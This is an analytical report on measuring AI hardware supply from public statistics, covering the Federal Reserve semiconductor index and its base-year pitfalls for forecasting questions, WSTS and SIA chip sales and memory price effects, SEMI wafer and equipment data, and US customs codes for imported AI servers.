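The first estimate for December 2026 will use 2022 as the base year and, by the arithmetic above, should be near 160 before any effect of the benchmark revision. If that result were compared with the forecasts without conversion, it would fall far below their lower quartile of 278 and the forecasters would appear much too optimistic, but with both on the same base year, they would look almost exactly right.

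The conversion also assumes that everyone forecast on the old base, which is doubtful because Metaculus kept the question open until February 2025. Someone who looked up the index in 2024 would have found a value far below 200 and might reasonably have forecast a much lower number. They might also have found the wrong base year. In April 2024, *US Industrial Production*, a page from the financial data vendor YCharts, gave the March value as 125.64 and the base year as 2012. The series had already reached 198.8 on that base three years earlier, so the label was evidently out of date. A forecaster who believed it would have concluded that American chip production had fallen by 37 percent.

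The same confusion makes the two January 2030 questions hard to compare. Metaculus opened the second question after the base had changed, so although its median, 591, is 41 percent higher than the first, the difference may not reflect growing optimism during 2021. If the second question's nine forecasters were using the new base, they expected output to grow by about 20 percent a year from May 2021, compared with about 9 percent a year for the first question. If some were thinking in old-base numbers, the median mixes two units and has no clear meaning.

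### How to write a question about a revisable series

A description in words is not enough to identify a series. The question's wording matches IPB53122S, one of the Federal Reserve's market-group series, which classify output by expected use, in this case as material for other industrial production. The industry group NAICS 3344 has its own series, IPG3344S. For January 2026, IPB53122S was 184.4 and IPG3344S was 175.2, although the two figures come from releases a month apart. FRED also carries IPG3344N, the same industry series without seasonal adjustment, which rose from 163.0 in February 2026 to 185.3 in March. A forecaster who mistook one code for another could be wrong by more than the width of the middle half of the April 2021 forecast.

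The question should also name the data vintage. In July 2026, FRED showed that the industry group's output had grown by 10.8 percent in the year to June. By November, the figure for the same period had risen to 14.2 percent, even without an annual revision in between. A Metaculus question asking whether growth would exceed 12 percent would have resolved no on the July data and yes on the November data.

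The base year is simplest to handle by asking for a growth rate:

growth = (index in the final month ÷ index in the starting month − 1) × 100

The base year then cancels out if both values come from the same release. Comparing April 2021 from the May release (198.8) with May 2021 from the June release (122.3) would have produced a spurious one-month fall of 38 percent in chip production.

A better version of the December 2026 question would therefore have been: "By what percentage will IPB53122S for December 2026 exceed its value for December 2020, taking both values from the first G.17 release that includes December 2026?" It would need to resolve in 2027. Metaculus scheduled the actual question to resolve on December 31, 2026, about two weeks before the first estimate is due. The better version should also state how it resolves if a government shutdown delays the release or the Federal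 Reserve discontinues the series.

Question writers still have to choose whether to score forecasts against the first release or a later revision. Using the first release settles the question quickly, but it partly tests whether forecasters can predict an estimate based on incomplete data. The next annual revision is closer to what factories made, but waiting for it can take a year or more. Past revisions can change the answer more when the question covers a longer period. Growth since 2020, for example, depends on every benchmark revision since then. For a question meant to track AI hardware over a few months, the first release is probably good enough.

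### What a correct forecast would have told anyone about AI compute

A forecaster who knew the index's December 2026 value in advance would have learned very little about AI compute. Prieto had a similar doubt about the tournament's questions on the TOP500, a ranking of supercomputers, noting that these machines mostly run numerical simulations and that some of the fastest didn't have GPUs. The Federal Reserve's index is an even less direct measure of AI compute, since it leaves out the accelerators made in Taiwan.

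The forecasts are evidence that the index is only weakly connected to the supply of AI accelerators. The November 2021 question closed in March 2021, long before the AI boom, and its median was about 10 percent above the December 2020 level after conversion. Since 2021, output of the industry group has grown by an average of about 9.5 percent a year. A forecaster who extended the median's pace would therefore have got the index about right without anticipating the boom or the enormous increase in the supply of accelerators.

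Suppose that in 2020 someone gave a 20 percent probability to an AI hardware boom by 2026. They thought the index had a 50 percent chance of passing 200 (with 2017 as 100) if the boom came and a 45 percent chance if it didn't. Learning that the index would pass 200 should have raised their probability of a boom to 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.36), or about 22 percent. For a measure that tracked accelerators closely, those chances might have been 90 and 10 percent, and the same person's estimate would have risen to 69 percent.

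The connection may be getting stronger. Growth in the industry group's output rose from 4 percent during 2023 to 14.5 percent in the year to October 2026, and demand from data centres is a plausible cause. But growth could also have risen because new domestic plants are making chips that companies would otherwise have imported, which would not increase the world's supply.

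## World chip sales as reported by the industry

World chip sales include accelerators from Taiwanese plants, so they avoid the largest coverage gap in the Federal Reserve's index. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) announces them each month, using figures that World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS) compiles. Sales reached $517.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 24.1 percent more than in the second, according to ПРАЙМ's *Мировые продажи полупроводников в III квартале выросли на 24%* (2026), a Russian news agency's summary of the SIA release. Dir.bg's *Световните продажби на чипове достигнаха рекордните 517,7 млрд. долара за тримесечие* (2026) reports that growth exceeded 20 percent for the third consecutive quarter. Accelerators contributed, but most of the growth came from memory chips, whose prices rose steeply.

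### How companies' sales become a world total

WSTS is a non-profit organisation of about 50 chip companies. Members use an online form to report the value and number of chips they have sold each month or, in some cases, each quarter. According to WSTS's *Semiconductor market insights* (2024), data-collection agents in each region then check the entries, ask the company about anything odd and make the data anonymous, and a worldwide agent adds up the regional totals. Members receive the results within four weeks of the end of the month. WSTS itself cannot see an individual company's figures.

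Members receive far more detail than SIA announces. According to WSTS's *Market Statistics*, the monthly Blue Book gives revenue for 205 product categories and unit counts for 241, and breaks down 57 categories across five regions. Non-members can subscribe to some reports. WSTS's *Organization* page also offers a free file of historical billings (invoiced sales) through September 2026.

In its product classification for 2018, WSTS (2017) defined a sale's region as the place to which the chip company ships the product. A processor shipped to a server factory in Taiwan therefore counts as an Asian sale, even if the server ends up in Texas. The Americas region includes Mexico, where contract manufacturers assemble servers for American buyers. Sales in the Americas rose 191.7 percent in the year to September 2026, more than in any other region ПРАЙМ lists, but that figure doesn't measure how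 many chips reached American data centres.

Nvidia does not appear to report its sales to WSTS. As of March 2026, the Americas group in WSTS's *Member Companies* included Micron, Sandisk and Texas Instruments, but not Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Broadcom, Qualcomm or Marvell. Fabless companies can join, according to WSTS's *Membership* page, and the fee is unlikely to deter them, since the largest companies pay only $26,000. Nvidia belongs to SIA, and SIA's *WSTS Login* page lists Nvidia's general counsel as an SIA director, but companies can join either organisation without joining the other.

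WSTS still tries to cover the whole market by adding estimates for companies that don't take part, according to its *Basic Principles of Data Collection and Report Generation*. The world total should therefore include an outside estimate of chip sales by Nvidia, the largest seller of accelerators. Nvidia's financial quarter that includes September runs to late October, and SIA announced third-quarter sales on November 3, 2026, probably before Nvidia had published its accounts. WSTS presumably had to project Nvidia's September sales from earlier results.

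A custom survey of accelerators would be difficult to arrange. Only WSTS members can take part in its custom surveys, and each survey needs at least three participants, none with more than 60 percent of the market in any segment. Even if Nvidia joined WSTS, its share of accelerator sales would probably exceed that limit.

### Accelerators, HBM and in-house chips

WSTS's public tables divide integrated circuits into analog, micro, logic and memory. The micro category includes conventional microprocessors and microcontrollers. Accelerators most naturally belong in logic, which in the 2018 classification includes chips that a manufacturer designs for a specific use, such as servers. WSTS's December 2026 release supports this reading. It cites investment in AI accelerators as a reason for growth in logic, according to the Taiwanese news report *WSTS 估明年全球半導體產值將突破2.5兆美元 提早達到2030目標* (聯合新聞網, 2026).

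HBM is a form of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, so a stack that SK Hynix sells to Nvidia should count as memory. Nvidia then sells the HBM again as part of the finished accelerator. Under the 2018 rules, members should split the sale of a multichip package among the relevant categories where possible, and otherwise put the whole amount in the category that best describes the product's function. Suppose an accelerator sells for $30,000 and contains HBM that cost Nvidia $5,000. SK Hynix's sale adds $5,000 to memory. Nvidia's sale then adds either $30,000 to logic, or about $25,000 to logic and another $5,000 to memory. Unless WSTS subtracts the purchased memory from its estimate for Nvidia, the world total includes the same HBM twice.

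Chips that a cloud company designs for its own use may or may not be counted in the World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS) total, depending on who sells them. Under the 2018 rules, a chip company that makes a product to a customer's design reports what it charges that customer, usually in the logic category. This would apply to the TPUs that Google buys through Broadcom, although WSTS would have to estimate the amount because Broadcom isn't a member. The rules don't specifically mention chips that a cloud company orders directly from a foundry, which makes chips to other firms' designs. The cloud company doesn't sell these chips, and a pure foundry can't join WSTS because membership is limited to companies that design and sell chips under their own names. The total could therefore omit these chips unless WSTS estimates them separately.

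Even when WSTS counts an in-house chip, the recorded price can be much lower than that of an equivalent Nvidia product. Suppose a cloud company can either buy accelerators from Nvidia at $30,000 each or design its own and pay a supplier $10,000 each. If the chips perform equally well, each in-house chip adds as much computing capacity as an Nvidia chip but only a third as much to chip sales. A shift towards in-house chips would therefore make logic sales understate growth in AI compute.

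WSTS appears to count only part of Nvidia's revenue in its logic category. Nvidia's revenue of $215.9 billion in fiscal 2026 equals 72 percent of the $299.5 billion that WSTS gives for world logic sales in 2025. That would leave about $84 billion for all other logic chips, including smartphone processors and the chips of Broadcom and Qualcomm, which seems too little even allowing for the one-month difference between the two years. A likely explanation is that Nvidia's revenue includes networking equipment and complete systems, whereas WSTS counts only semiconductors. For the same reason, Nvidia's share of the chip market is probably less than the 27 percent implied by SemiMedia's *Global market surges on strong AI-driven demand* (2025), which gives quarterly revenue of $57 billion for Nvidia and $208 billion for the world market.

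### Monthly figures that cover three months

SIA's "monthly" sales figure is the average of the latest three months. SIA initially reported sales of $208.4 billion for the third quarter of 2025 and $69.5 billion for September, which is a third of the quarterly total. The $172.6 billion it reported for September 2026 is likewise a third of that quarter's $517.7 billion.

Averaging removes some of the noise that arises when companies rush to ship products before a quarter ends, but it changes the meaning of a monthly growth rate. The September average covers July, August and September, and the August average covers June, July and August. July and August appear in both, so

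September figure − August figure = (September sales − June sales) ÷ 3

SIA's figure for September 2026 was 7.9 percent, or about $12.6 billion, higher than its August figure. Because each figure is a three-month average, actual sales were about $38 billion higher in September than in June. Averaging also delays signs of a downturn. If sales had been steady and then fell by 30 percent in one month, SIA's figure would at first fall by only 10 percent.

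Later revisions have been fairly small. SIA raised its figure for December 2025 from $78.9 billion to $79.6 billion within a month, and its total for 2025 has risen from $791.7 billion to $795.6 billion, or 0.5 percent. The higher total raised growth in 2025 from 25.6 percent to 26.2 percent, compared with 2024 sales of $630.5 billion. That change of 0.6 percentage points is smaller than the average revision of 1.6 points in the Federal Reserve's semiconductor series, but it covers only one year. The revisions could come from late reports by members, or from better estimates for non-members once those companies publish their accounts.

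Growth rates still depend on whether the earlier figure is the original or a revised one. SIA reported that sales in September 2026 were 146.8 percent higher than a year earlier, which implies that it had revised the September 2025 figure to about $69.9 billion. Comparing the new quarterly total with the $208.4 billion first published for the same quarter of 2025 gives growth of 148 percent. A difference of one or two percentage points matters little when growth is this large, but it would matter in a year when sales grew by 5 percent.

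### How the forecast for 2026 more than doubled

WSTS also forecasts the market twice a year. Its members submit their expectations, WSTS combines them statistically, and members' market experts agree on a final version at a meeting. The forecasters have access to the detailed data, yet they greatly underestimated sales in 2026. The table shows successive forecasts for that year, in billions of dollars. The components come from WSTS (2025), WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market Surges Beyond USD 1.5 Trillion in 2026* (2026) and, for the latest forecast, Libnanews (2026), a Lebanese news site.

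| Forecast issued | Total, 2026 | Memory | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | 761 | – | – |
| Autumn 2025 | 975 | 295 | 391 |
| Spring 2026 | 1,511 | 804 | 411 |
| December 1, 2026 | 1,803 | 1,023 | 465 |

Memory accounts for 88 percent of the increase in the WSTS forecast between autumn 2025 and December 2026, so the totals alone could lead readers to overestimate new demand for accelerators. WSTS more than tripled its memory forecast and raised its logic forecast by 19 percent. The $74 billion increase in logic is about a tenth of the increase in memory, but it is still a useful signal for forecasters of AI hardware because it could buy a lot of accelerators.

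Between the two forecasts of 2026, WSTS issued an update in August that put the year's sales at $1,655 billion. WSTS replaced its second-quarter forecast with actual data but left its assumptions about later growth unchanged (WSTS, 2026), so the update deserves less weight than a new expert forecast.

The revision to the 2025 total can make forecasts of the same sales look slightly different. In *AI sends the semiconductor market toward US$1.6T*, Tsai (2026), an analyst at the technology publisher DIGITIMES, predicted in September that the market would grow by 109.1 percent from the unrevised figure of $791.7 billion, which implies sales of about $1,655 billion. The WSTS update predicted the same sales but reported growth of 108 percent because it started from the revised figure.

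By December, recorded sales made up about two-thirds of the total forecast for 2026. WSTS put first-half sales at $702 billion, according to 聯合新聞網's *WSTS 上修今年全球半導體產值預測 記憶體產值大增遠超預期53個百分點* (2026), and adding SIA's third-quarter figure gives about $1,220 billion. The forecast implies fourth-quarter sales of about $583 billion, 13 percent more than in the third quarter. Memory is likely to remain dominant even if the total for 2026 changes.

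### How much of the growth was price

In the December forecast, memory sales rise from $230 billion in 2025 to $1,023 billion in 2026, which accounts for 79 percent of the market's growth. Logic sales rise from $300 billion to $465 billion, accounting for 16 percent of the growth, and all other products account for the remaining 5 percent. Comparing sales with a physical measure helps show whether chip makers are actually producing much more.

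SEMI publishes one each quarter. It collects data on shipments of blank silicon wafers and adds up their area. In the third quarter of 2026, wafer makers shipped 3,756 million square inches, 13.4 percent more than a year earlier, according to SEMI's *Worldwide Silicon Wafer Shipments Increase 13.4% Year-on-Year in Q3 2026* (2026). Chip sales over the same period can be split into two parts:

growth factor of sales = growth factor of wafer area × growth factor of sales per square inch

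With SIA's revised figures, sales grew by a factor of 2.47, the product of a 1.134-fold increase in wafer area and a 2.18-fold increase in sales per square inch of silicon, from about $63 to about $138. In logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition, wafer area accounts for 14 percent of the growth in sales and the higher value of chips per square inch accounts for the other 86 percent.

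That higher value reflects more than price increases, because sales per square inch also rise when manufacturers make a larger share of expensive products or fit more memory or computing power onto the same area. Wafer shipments and chip sales in the same quarter also don't match exactly, because blank wafers take months to become finished chips. But shipments in the second quarter of 2026 were only 3,573 million square inches, so allowing for a one-quarter lag doesn't show a surge in volume. Sales from inventory could explain part of the gap but are very unlikely to explain a doubling.

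For memory, counting bits is the best way to separate price from quantity. The Blue Book should make this possible for DRAM, because the 2018 classification converts chips of different sizes into units of one gigabit. A subscriber can divide DRAM sales by the number of these units to get an average price per gigabit. The public forecast has no bit count for 2026, but it puts memory sales at 4.45 times their 2025 level, and simple assumptions are enough to estimate how much prices must rise to reach that.

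| Assumed growth in bits shipped | Implied rise in average price per bit |
|---|---|
| 20% | 271% |
| 50% | 197% |
| 100% | 122% |

Even if memory makers shipped twice as many bits, which seems unlikely given the modest growth in wafer area, the average price per bit would more than double. WSTS attributes the rise in memory sales to both higher average prices and demand from AI infrastructure.

HBM alone can't explain the increase. Epoch AI put the HBM market at $35 billion in 2025, about 15 percent of all memory sales. If it tripled in 2026, the extra $70 billion would be only 9 percent of the forecast increase in memory sales. The forecast for flash memory, which stores data in solid-state drives and phones, is further evidence of a general price rise. The research firm Gartner expected sales of the main type, NAND flash, to grow by 371.9 percent in 2026, compared with 246.6 percent for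 DRAM, according to IT-Online's *Semiconductor revenue on track to hit $1,6trn this year* (2026). HBM is a kind of DRAM, so if accelerators were directly responsible for most of the growth, forecast growth should be higher for DRAM than for NAND. Monthly figures for Korean memory exports, covered in a later section, also show the price rise.

Gartner's August forecast attributes 83 percent of the market's growth in 2026 to memory, close to the share in the WSTS forecast. This agreement supports the estimate, but perhaps only weakly, because WSTS says that most semiconductor research firms rely on its data. Gartner expected sales of everything except memory to grow by 21.9 percent, while the December WSTS forecast implies 38 percent. Growth in the part of the market most relevant to accelerators is therefore also uncertain.

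Demand from AI data centres, which need large amounts of ordinary memory and storage as well as HBM, is still a large part of why prices rose. But high prices can increase sales while reducing the amount of computing capacity that companies can afford. Suppose a cloud company has $10 billion to spend on servers, and each server costs $50,000, including $5,000 of memory. The company can buy 200,000 servers. If the price of memory triples and other prices stay the same, a server costs $60,000 and the company can buy about 167,000. Memory makers' sales to the company rise from $1 billion to $2.5 billion, while the number of servers it buys falls by a sixth.

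### What wafers and equipment show about accelerators

Wafer area excludes price, but it is still a poor guide to accelerator supply because accelerators use so little of it that their production could double without visibly changing the total. In the earlier example of TSMC's Arizona plant, a wafer yielded 60 accelerator dies. At that rate, ten million dies would need about 167,000 wafers. A standard 300-millimetre wafer covers about 110 square inches, so those wafers would use about 18 million square inches of silicon, or 0.5 percent of what wafer makers shipped in the third quarter of 2026.

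HBM adds to the silicon that each accelerator requires, and advanced packaging also uses wafers. SEMI cited packaging and AI-related demand as reasons for the growth in wafer shipments, but it also cited industrial demand, including robotics and power supplies, and the published total doesn't separate these uses. Wafer area is useful mainly for checking whether a rise in chip sales reflects a general increase in production, which the 2026 rise mostly did not.

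SEMI's statistics on chip-making equipment are more useful for judging future supply. SEMI (2026) reported that equipment makers billed $48.84 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45 percent more than a year earlier. Second-quarter billings were $40.53 billion, a year-over-year increase of 23 percent (SEMI, 2026). The data come from members of SEMI and its Japanese counterpart. SEMI published the third-quarter figure on December 3, about two months after the quarter ended.

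Equipment has to be installed and tested before it produces chips, so a rise in billings affects output only later. The 45 percent increase suggests more manufacturing capacity in 2027 and beyond, but the total doesn't show how much of it will make accelerators, because it includes equipment for ordinary flash memory as well as advanced processors. The figures are also in current dollars, and one machine for an advanced process can cost many times as much as an older model. Subscribers receive a breakdown into more than 22 market segments and seven regions, which could show whether spending was rising on the equipment that HBM and advanced logic require.

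In July, SEMI (2026) forecast equipment sales of $165.9 billion for the year, up 23.2 percent, but this soon looked too low. The published growth rates imply billings of about $36.5 billion in the first quarter and about $126 billion over the first three quarters. If the forecast and the quarterly reports cover the same equipment, the forecast would be right only if billings fell by 18 percent from the third quarter to the fourth. The evidence for future chip supply thus strengthened during 2026, although by much less than the rise in chip sales would suggest.

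### Logic sales as a proxy for accelerators

Logic sales are the best public proxy for accelerators in the WSTS data. They include accelerators but exclude direct sales of memory, so they avoid most of the price rise that distorts the total. In the December forecast, logic sales grow by 55 percent in 2026, compared with 127 percent for the whole market.

The advantage would have been hard to see in 2025, when memory sales grew by 39.0 percent and logic sales by 38.8 percent, according to the World Semiconductor Council, a forum of national and regional chip associations (WSC 2026). In 2026 memory sales grew more than six times as fast as logic sales, so the close match a year earlier could have arisen for reasons unrelated to the quantity of interest.

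Logic still includes many other products, such as phone processors, display drivers and networking chips. To estimate accelerator growth from the category, one has to assume how much of it consisted of accelerators in 2025 and how fast the rest grew. If accelerators made up a share *a* of logic sales and sales of other logic chips grew at a rate *g*, then:

accelerator growth = [1.55 − (1 − *a*) × (1 + *g*)] ÷ *a* − 1

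The table shows the growth in accelerator sales in 2026 that different assumptions imply.

| Accelerators' share of logic sales in 2025 | Other logic flat | Other logic up 10% | Other logic up 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 138% | 123% | 108% |
| 50% | 110% | 100% | 90% |
| 60% | 92% | 85% | 78% |

On these assumptions, accelerator sales grew by between 78 and 138 percent. That range is wide, but it rules out flat sales and is much more informative than total chip sales. It also provides a rough check on counts that researchers build from company accounts. A count that implied 300 percent growth in accelerator revenue would be difficult to reconcile with the logic figures, unless WSTS had badly underestimated sales by non-members such as Nvidia. That possibility is the main weakness of the check, because any error in WSTS's estimate for Nvidia would pass directly into the logic total.

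WSTS's public tables also don't show how the price of an H100-equivalent changed, so a forecaster can't use them alone to convert growth in accelerator revenue into growth in computing capacity.

The Blue Book's narrower categories could improve the estimate. The 2018 classification has separate lines for application-specific logic in computer systems and for customer-designed chips in computers and peripherals. Together, these lines would probably include most accelerators and exclude phone processors and display drivers. Their sales value would be more useful to subscribers than their unit counts, because a $30,000 accelerator and a cheap desktop PC chip each count as one unit.

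## US customs data on imported AI servers

US customs data record AI hardware at a later step than chip sales do, when the finished server enters the country on its way to a data centre. Unlike the WSTS total, they don't rely on an estimate for Nvidia, because the law requires every importer to declare its goods. The declaration gives a server's legal category and its price in current dollars, but not the number of accelerators inside.

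### From a customs entry to a published figure

When a truck carrying a rack of servers arrives in El Paso from Ciudad Juárez, Mexico, the importer or its broker files an electronic entry with US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), giving the ten-digit code, value, quantity and country of origin of the goods. The value is normally the price paid, without international freight, insurance or US duty. CBP passes the data to the Census Bureau, which checks for implausible entries and adds up the rest by code, country and month. Anyone can download the ten-digit totals.

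The Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publish the figures about five weeks after the end of each month. They published the July 2026 data on September 3 and the September data on November 4. *U.S. International Trade in Goods and Services, July 2026* (BEA, 2026) groups the codes into "end-use" categories, including computers, computer accessories and semiconductors. In July, imports in these three categories rose by a total of $14.7 billion, while goods imports as a whole rose by $12.0 billion (BEA, 2026).

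An advance estimate of total goods trade comes out about a week before the full release, and economists watch it closely because the GDP calculation subtracts imports. The estimate for October 2026, published on November 27, put goods imports at a record $365.3 billion. Imports of capital goods, the category that includes servers, were 80.0 percent higher than a year earlier, according to the news report *US goods trade deficit deteriorates further as AI helps to lift imports* (2026). Osmonbekov (2026), in *Trump, the trade deficit and AI*, linked the record to AI. This link is plausible, but confirming it requires the full release because the advance estimate doesn't separate servers from aircraft or machine tools.

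Government shutdowns can make the wait for data much longer. Book's *November Economic Indicators Update* notes that the August 2025 figures came out only on November 19. The September figures followed in December.

Each release also revises the previous month, and every June the agencies revise several years at once. The U.S. Census Bureau's *U.S. International Trade in Goods and Services, Annual Revision* (2026), dated June 9, revised goods data back to 2021. It corrected earlier data, recalculated seasonal factors and moved several commodities between end-use categories. Such moves can change the reported growth of "computers" without any change in trade. These moves don't affect the totals for individual HS codes, so those totals are safer for comparisons over several years.

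### Four codes for AI hardware

Most AI hardware enters the United States under one of four six-digit codes.

| Code | Goods covered | AI hardware it can include | Other goods it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | Processing units | Complete AI servers and racks | Ordinary servers |
| 8471.80 | Other units of computers | Server baseboards, which hold several accelerators | Control and adapter units |
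| 8473.30 | Computer parts and accessories | Graphics cards, server boards | Ordinary motherboards, memory modules |
| 8542.31 | Processors and controllers | Accelerators shipped as separate chips | Phone processors, microcontrollers |

De Soyres and colleagues found that 8542.31.0040, the ten-digit US code for GPUs, records far too few of them, probably because GPUs arrive inside larger products. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, for example, is a rack with 18 compute trays of four GPUs each. In a March 2026 ruling, U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The classification, country of origin, and eligibility under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* puts the whole rack under 8471.50.0150, so its 72 GPUs are not counted under the GPU code.

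The declared value of that rack also includes 36 conventional processors, memory, networking, cooling and a power module. The quantity field doesn't show the number of GPUs either, because importers report 8471.50.0150 in units. A complete rack with 72 GPUs counts as one unit, but the same GPUs would count as 18 units if the manufacturer shipped the rack's 18 trays separately and declared each as a processing unit.

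A narrower ten-digit code would solve much of this problem. The 484(f) Committee, an interagency group with members from CBP, the Census Bureau and the US International Trade Commission (USITC), creates these codes and decides which units importers must report, according to USITC's *484(f) Committee*. In 2026 it gave many products their own codes, but not AI servers. The changes for January and February, in USITC's *484(f) Committee Changes to the HTS and Schedule B*, separated organic rolled oats from other rolled oats, and the USITC list for July separated hydrogen-powered fork-lift trucks from other electric ones. Neither list added a code under 8471, 8473 or 8542. The requests in USITC's *Statistical Reporting Numbers Under Consideration* for spring 2026 don't mention servers or AI chips.

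The July list repeats a rule that importers of solar cells and panels must report their total watts at maximum power, so the data include the generating capacity of these imports as well as their cost. A similar rule for servers could require importers to report the number of accelerators or their rated power. Importers would know both figures, and either would be far more useful to forecasters than a count of racks.

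Tariff law contains the closest thing to an official definition of AI hardware. In January 2026 the government introduced a tariff on certain "semiconductor articles", which are goods under 8471.50, 8471.80 or 8473.30 that consist of or contain a logic chip with specified technical characteristics. CBP added the corresponding tariff codes to its filing system that month, according to a notice from its Cargo Systems Messaging Service. Importers report these codes in addition to the ordinary ones, so CBP can now identify some hardware by its chip's performance. But the standard import tables still use the ordinary codes, and thresholds written for a tariff may cover only some accelerators.

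### Three definitions of AI trade

De Soyres and his co-authors, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, define AI-related trade as the sum of codes 8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30. They leave out 8542.31 and the code for laptops, 8471.30, because both would bring in non-AI products. Their examples for the three codes are Nvidia's DGX server, its HGX baseboard and its GeForce RTX graphics card. The GeForce card is sold mainly to gamers, so even this narrow definition includes many products that never reach a data centre.

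By this measure, world trade in AI-related goods exceeded $272 billion in the first half of 2025, up 65 percent from a year earlier. Its share of all goods trade had doubled since 2018. Imports surged in the first quarter of 2025 and then stayed roughly flat through July, as growth in the United States offset declines in China and Hong Kong. Taiwan's exports of these goods to the United States reached about 14 percent of its GDP in the second quarter.

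Adding the codes together also reduces the disagreement between American and Taiwanese data. Each country recorded roughly $13 billion in July 2025, and the United States put more than $6.5 billion of that under 8471.50. Taiwan appears from the note to have reported less under 8471.50 than under either of the other codes. If so, its figure for 8471.50 was at most a third of its total, or about $4.3 billion, and that code alone would show at least 50 percent more trade in the American data than in the Taiwanese data.

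Researchers at the Minneapolis Fed had the opposite concern, that a short list of codes leaves out much of what a data centre needs. Waugh used a language model to rate the relevance of more than 18,000 codes to AI as high, medium or low, and it rated 645 of them high. Horwich (2026), in *Much more than microchips*, reports that US imports under these 645 codes were worth $379 billion in 2025, 72.6 percent more than in 2023, while imports under the low-relevance codes grew by 2.5 percent. The two groups had followed almost identical trends before 2024, which is some evidence that the model identified goods connected to the AI boom. Waugh got similar results with different prompts and with a simpler matching method that used no language model.

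The broad list includes power equipment, cooling systems and refined copper. Imports of refined copper rose by 150 percent in value between 2023 and 2025. Data centres use a lot of copper, but so do houses and cars, and in 2025 traders rushed copper into the United States because they expected a tariff on it. Customs data classify imports by product, so they don't show how much each of these causes contributed to the rise.

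The level is uncertain too. $379 billion was about 12 percent of US goods imports in 2025, based on category shares that the software company Shipping Solutions took from Census tables. The share in Waugh's paper is 23 percent, about twice as large, so the two figures can't cover the same set of goods.

The World Trade Organization's list is broader than the Federal Reserve's as well, and it includes raw silicon and chip-making equipment.

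| Definition | Trade covered | Level | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve, 3 six-digit codes | World | $272 billion in first half of 2025 | 65% in one year |
| Minneapolis Fed, 645 ten-digit codes | US imports | $379 billion in 2025 | 73% in two years |
| WTO, about 100 product lines | World | About 15% of goods trade in first half of 2025 | Nearly half of the growth in goods trade |

A broad definition makes AI trade look larger but usually makes its growth look slower. The Minneapolis figure works out to growth of about 31 percent a year, less than half the Federal Reserve's rate, although the two cover different countries and periods. The WTO's list, which covers about seven times as much trade as the three codes, dilutes growth even more. If everything else on the list had stayed flat, a 65 percent rise in the three codes would have raised the list's total by only 5 or 6 percent.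 The narrow definition is better for tracking accelerators, while the broad ones are better for studying how the buildout affects suppliers of other equipment.

The Census Bureau's "advanced technology products" category is easy to find but less useful than any of these, because it includes aerospace and biotechnology. Imports in the category rose from $103.2 billion in May 2026 to $141.2 billion in September, according to FRED's *U.S. Imports of Goods by Customs Basis from Advance Technology Products*, which isn't seasonally adjusted.

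### Servers that cross two borders

Taiwanese manufacturers now assemble many of their servers in Mexico. Kelly reports in *Taiwan firms key to nearshoring and reshoring to support AI boom* that Mexico's exports under heading 8471 more than doubled in 2025, to over $85 billion, and that most of this was servers, motherboards and components for data centres. Mexico's server exports reached $82.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to S&P Global's *Picture This* (August 2026). Over the 12 months to June, 93.9 percent of these exports went to the United States.

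Mexico adds very little of the hardware's value. Mexico News Daily's *Mexico in Numbers* cites a UBS estimate that more than 95 percent of the inputs used to make computers and other electronics in Mexico come from abroad. If a manufacturer sends $95,000 of server parts from Taiwan to Mexico and the finished server enters the United States at $100,000, world trade rises by $195,000 because it counts the parts twice. US imports rise by $100,000, the value of the server.

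Mexico imported $28.4 billion of servers from Taiwan in the first half of 2026, according to S&P Global. If Mexican plants used all of them in servers that they then exported, adding the two flows gives $111.3 billion, which overstates the $82.9 billion of hardware that left Mexico by 34 percent. Other Taiwanese parts could make the overcount larger. Mexico imported $43.9 billion of goods of all kinds from Taiwan, and if all of these were server parts under the three codes, the overcount would be 53 percent.

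The problem was much smaller in the period the Federal Reserve note covers. Mexico imported $15.1 billion of servers from Taiwan in all of 2025, so this route could have added at most 5 or 6 percent to the note's $272 billion for the first half. Repeating the calculation for 2026 would overstate growth, because part of the increase would come from the same hardware crossing one more border.

US import figures can also count hardware twice. If 95 percent of the value of Mexico's server exports came from abroad, its plants used about $79 billion of imported inputs, and at least $35 billion of that must have come from existing stocks or from countries other than Taiwan. The United States is one likely source. Horwich notes that Mexico is a major destination for American AI-related exports, and that Waugh thinks some supply chains cross the border several times. If an importer brings a $40,000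 accelerator board from Taiwan to Texas, sends it to Juárez and gets it back inside a $50,000 server, US imports include $90,000 for one accelerator. Subtracting the $40,000 of US exports leaves $50,000, the value of the server, so imports minus exports under the same codes is a better measure than imports alone.

Published figures for this trade differ widely. Mexico News Daily's *Mexico moves past Taiwan as the top AI server exporter* reports estimates by the Mexican bank Banamex, and *Implications of Increasing Mexican Exports of AI Data Servers*, a post on a trade-law blog, gives another set.

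| Source | Period in 2026 | Servers from Mexico to the US | Servers from Taiwan to the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P Global (exports × 93.9%) | January–June | $77.8 billion | – |
| Banamex | January–June | $60.4 billion | $72.2 billion |
| *Implications* | January–July | $46.9 billion | $53.5 billion |

The blog's figures are the lowest even though they cover an extra month, so they probably include fewer customs codes. Banamex's figures don't quite agree with each other either. It gives Mexico 34.5 percent of US server imports and Taiwan 36 percent, but its dollar figures imply total imports of $175 billion based on Mexico's share and $201 billion based on Taiwan's. The bank also labels the imports "AI servers" back to 2017, although the customs codes didn't separate AI servers from ordinary ones then and still don't.

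### How tariffs distort the data

Importers who expect a tariff bring goods in early. De Soyres and colleagues attribute part of the surge in imports in the first quarter of 2025 to this. S&P Global's April 2026 post *Picture this* found that US imports had become more volatile since the government raised tariffs in April 2025.

Early shipment changes when hardware appears in the data without changing how much companies install. If data centres install $100 billion of servers every quarter and importers bring $30 billion forward from the second quarter to the first, imports are $130 billion and then $70 billion, a 46 percent fall, even though installations stay constant. Adding up two or more quarters removes most of the distortion but means waiting longer to detect a change in the buildout.

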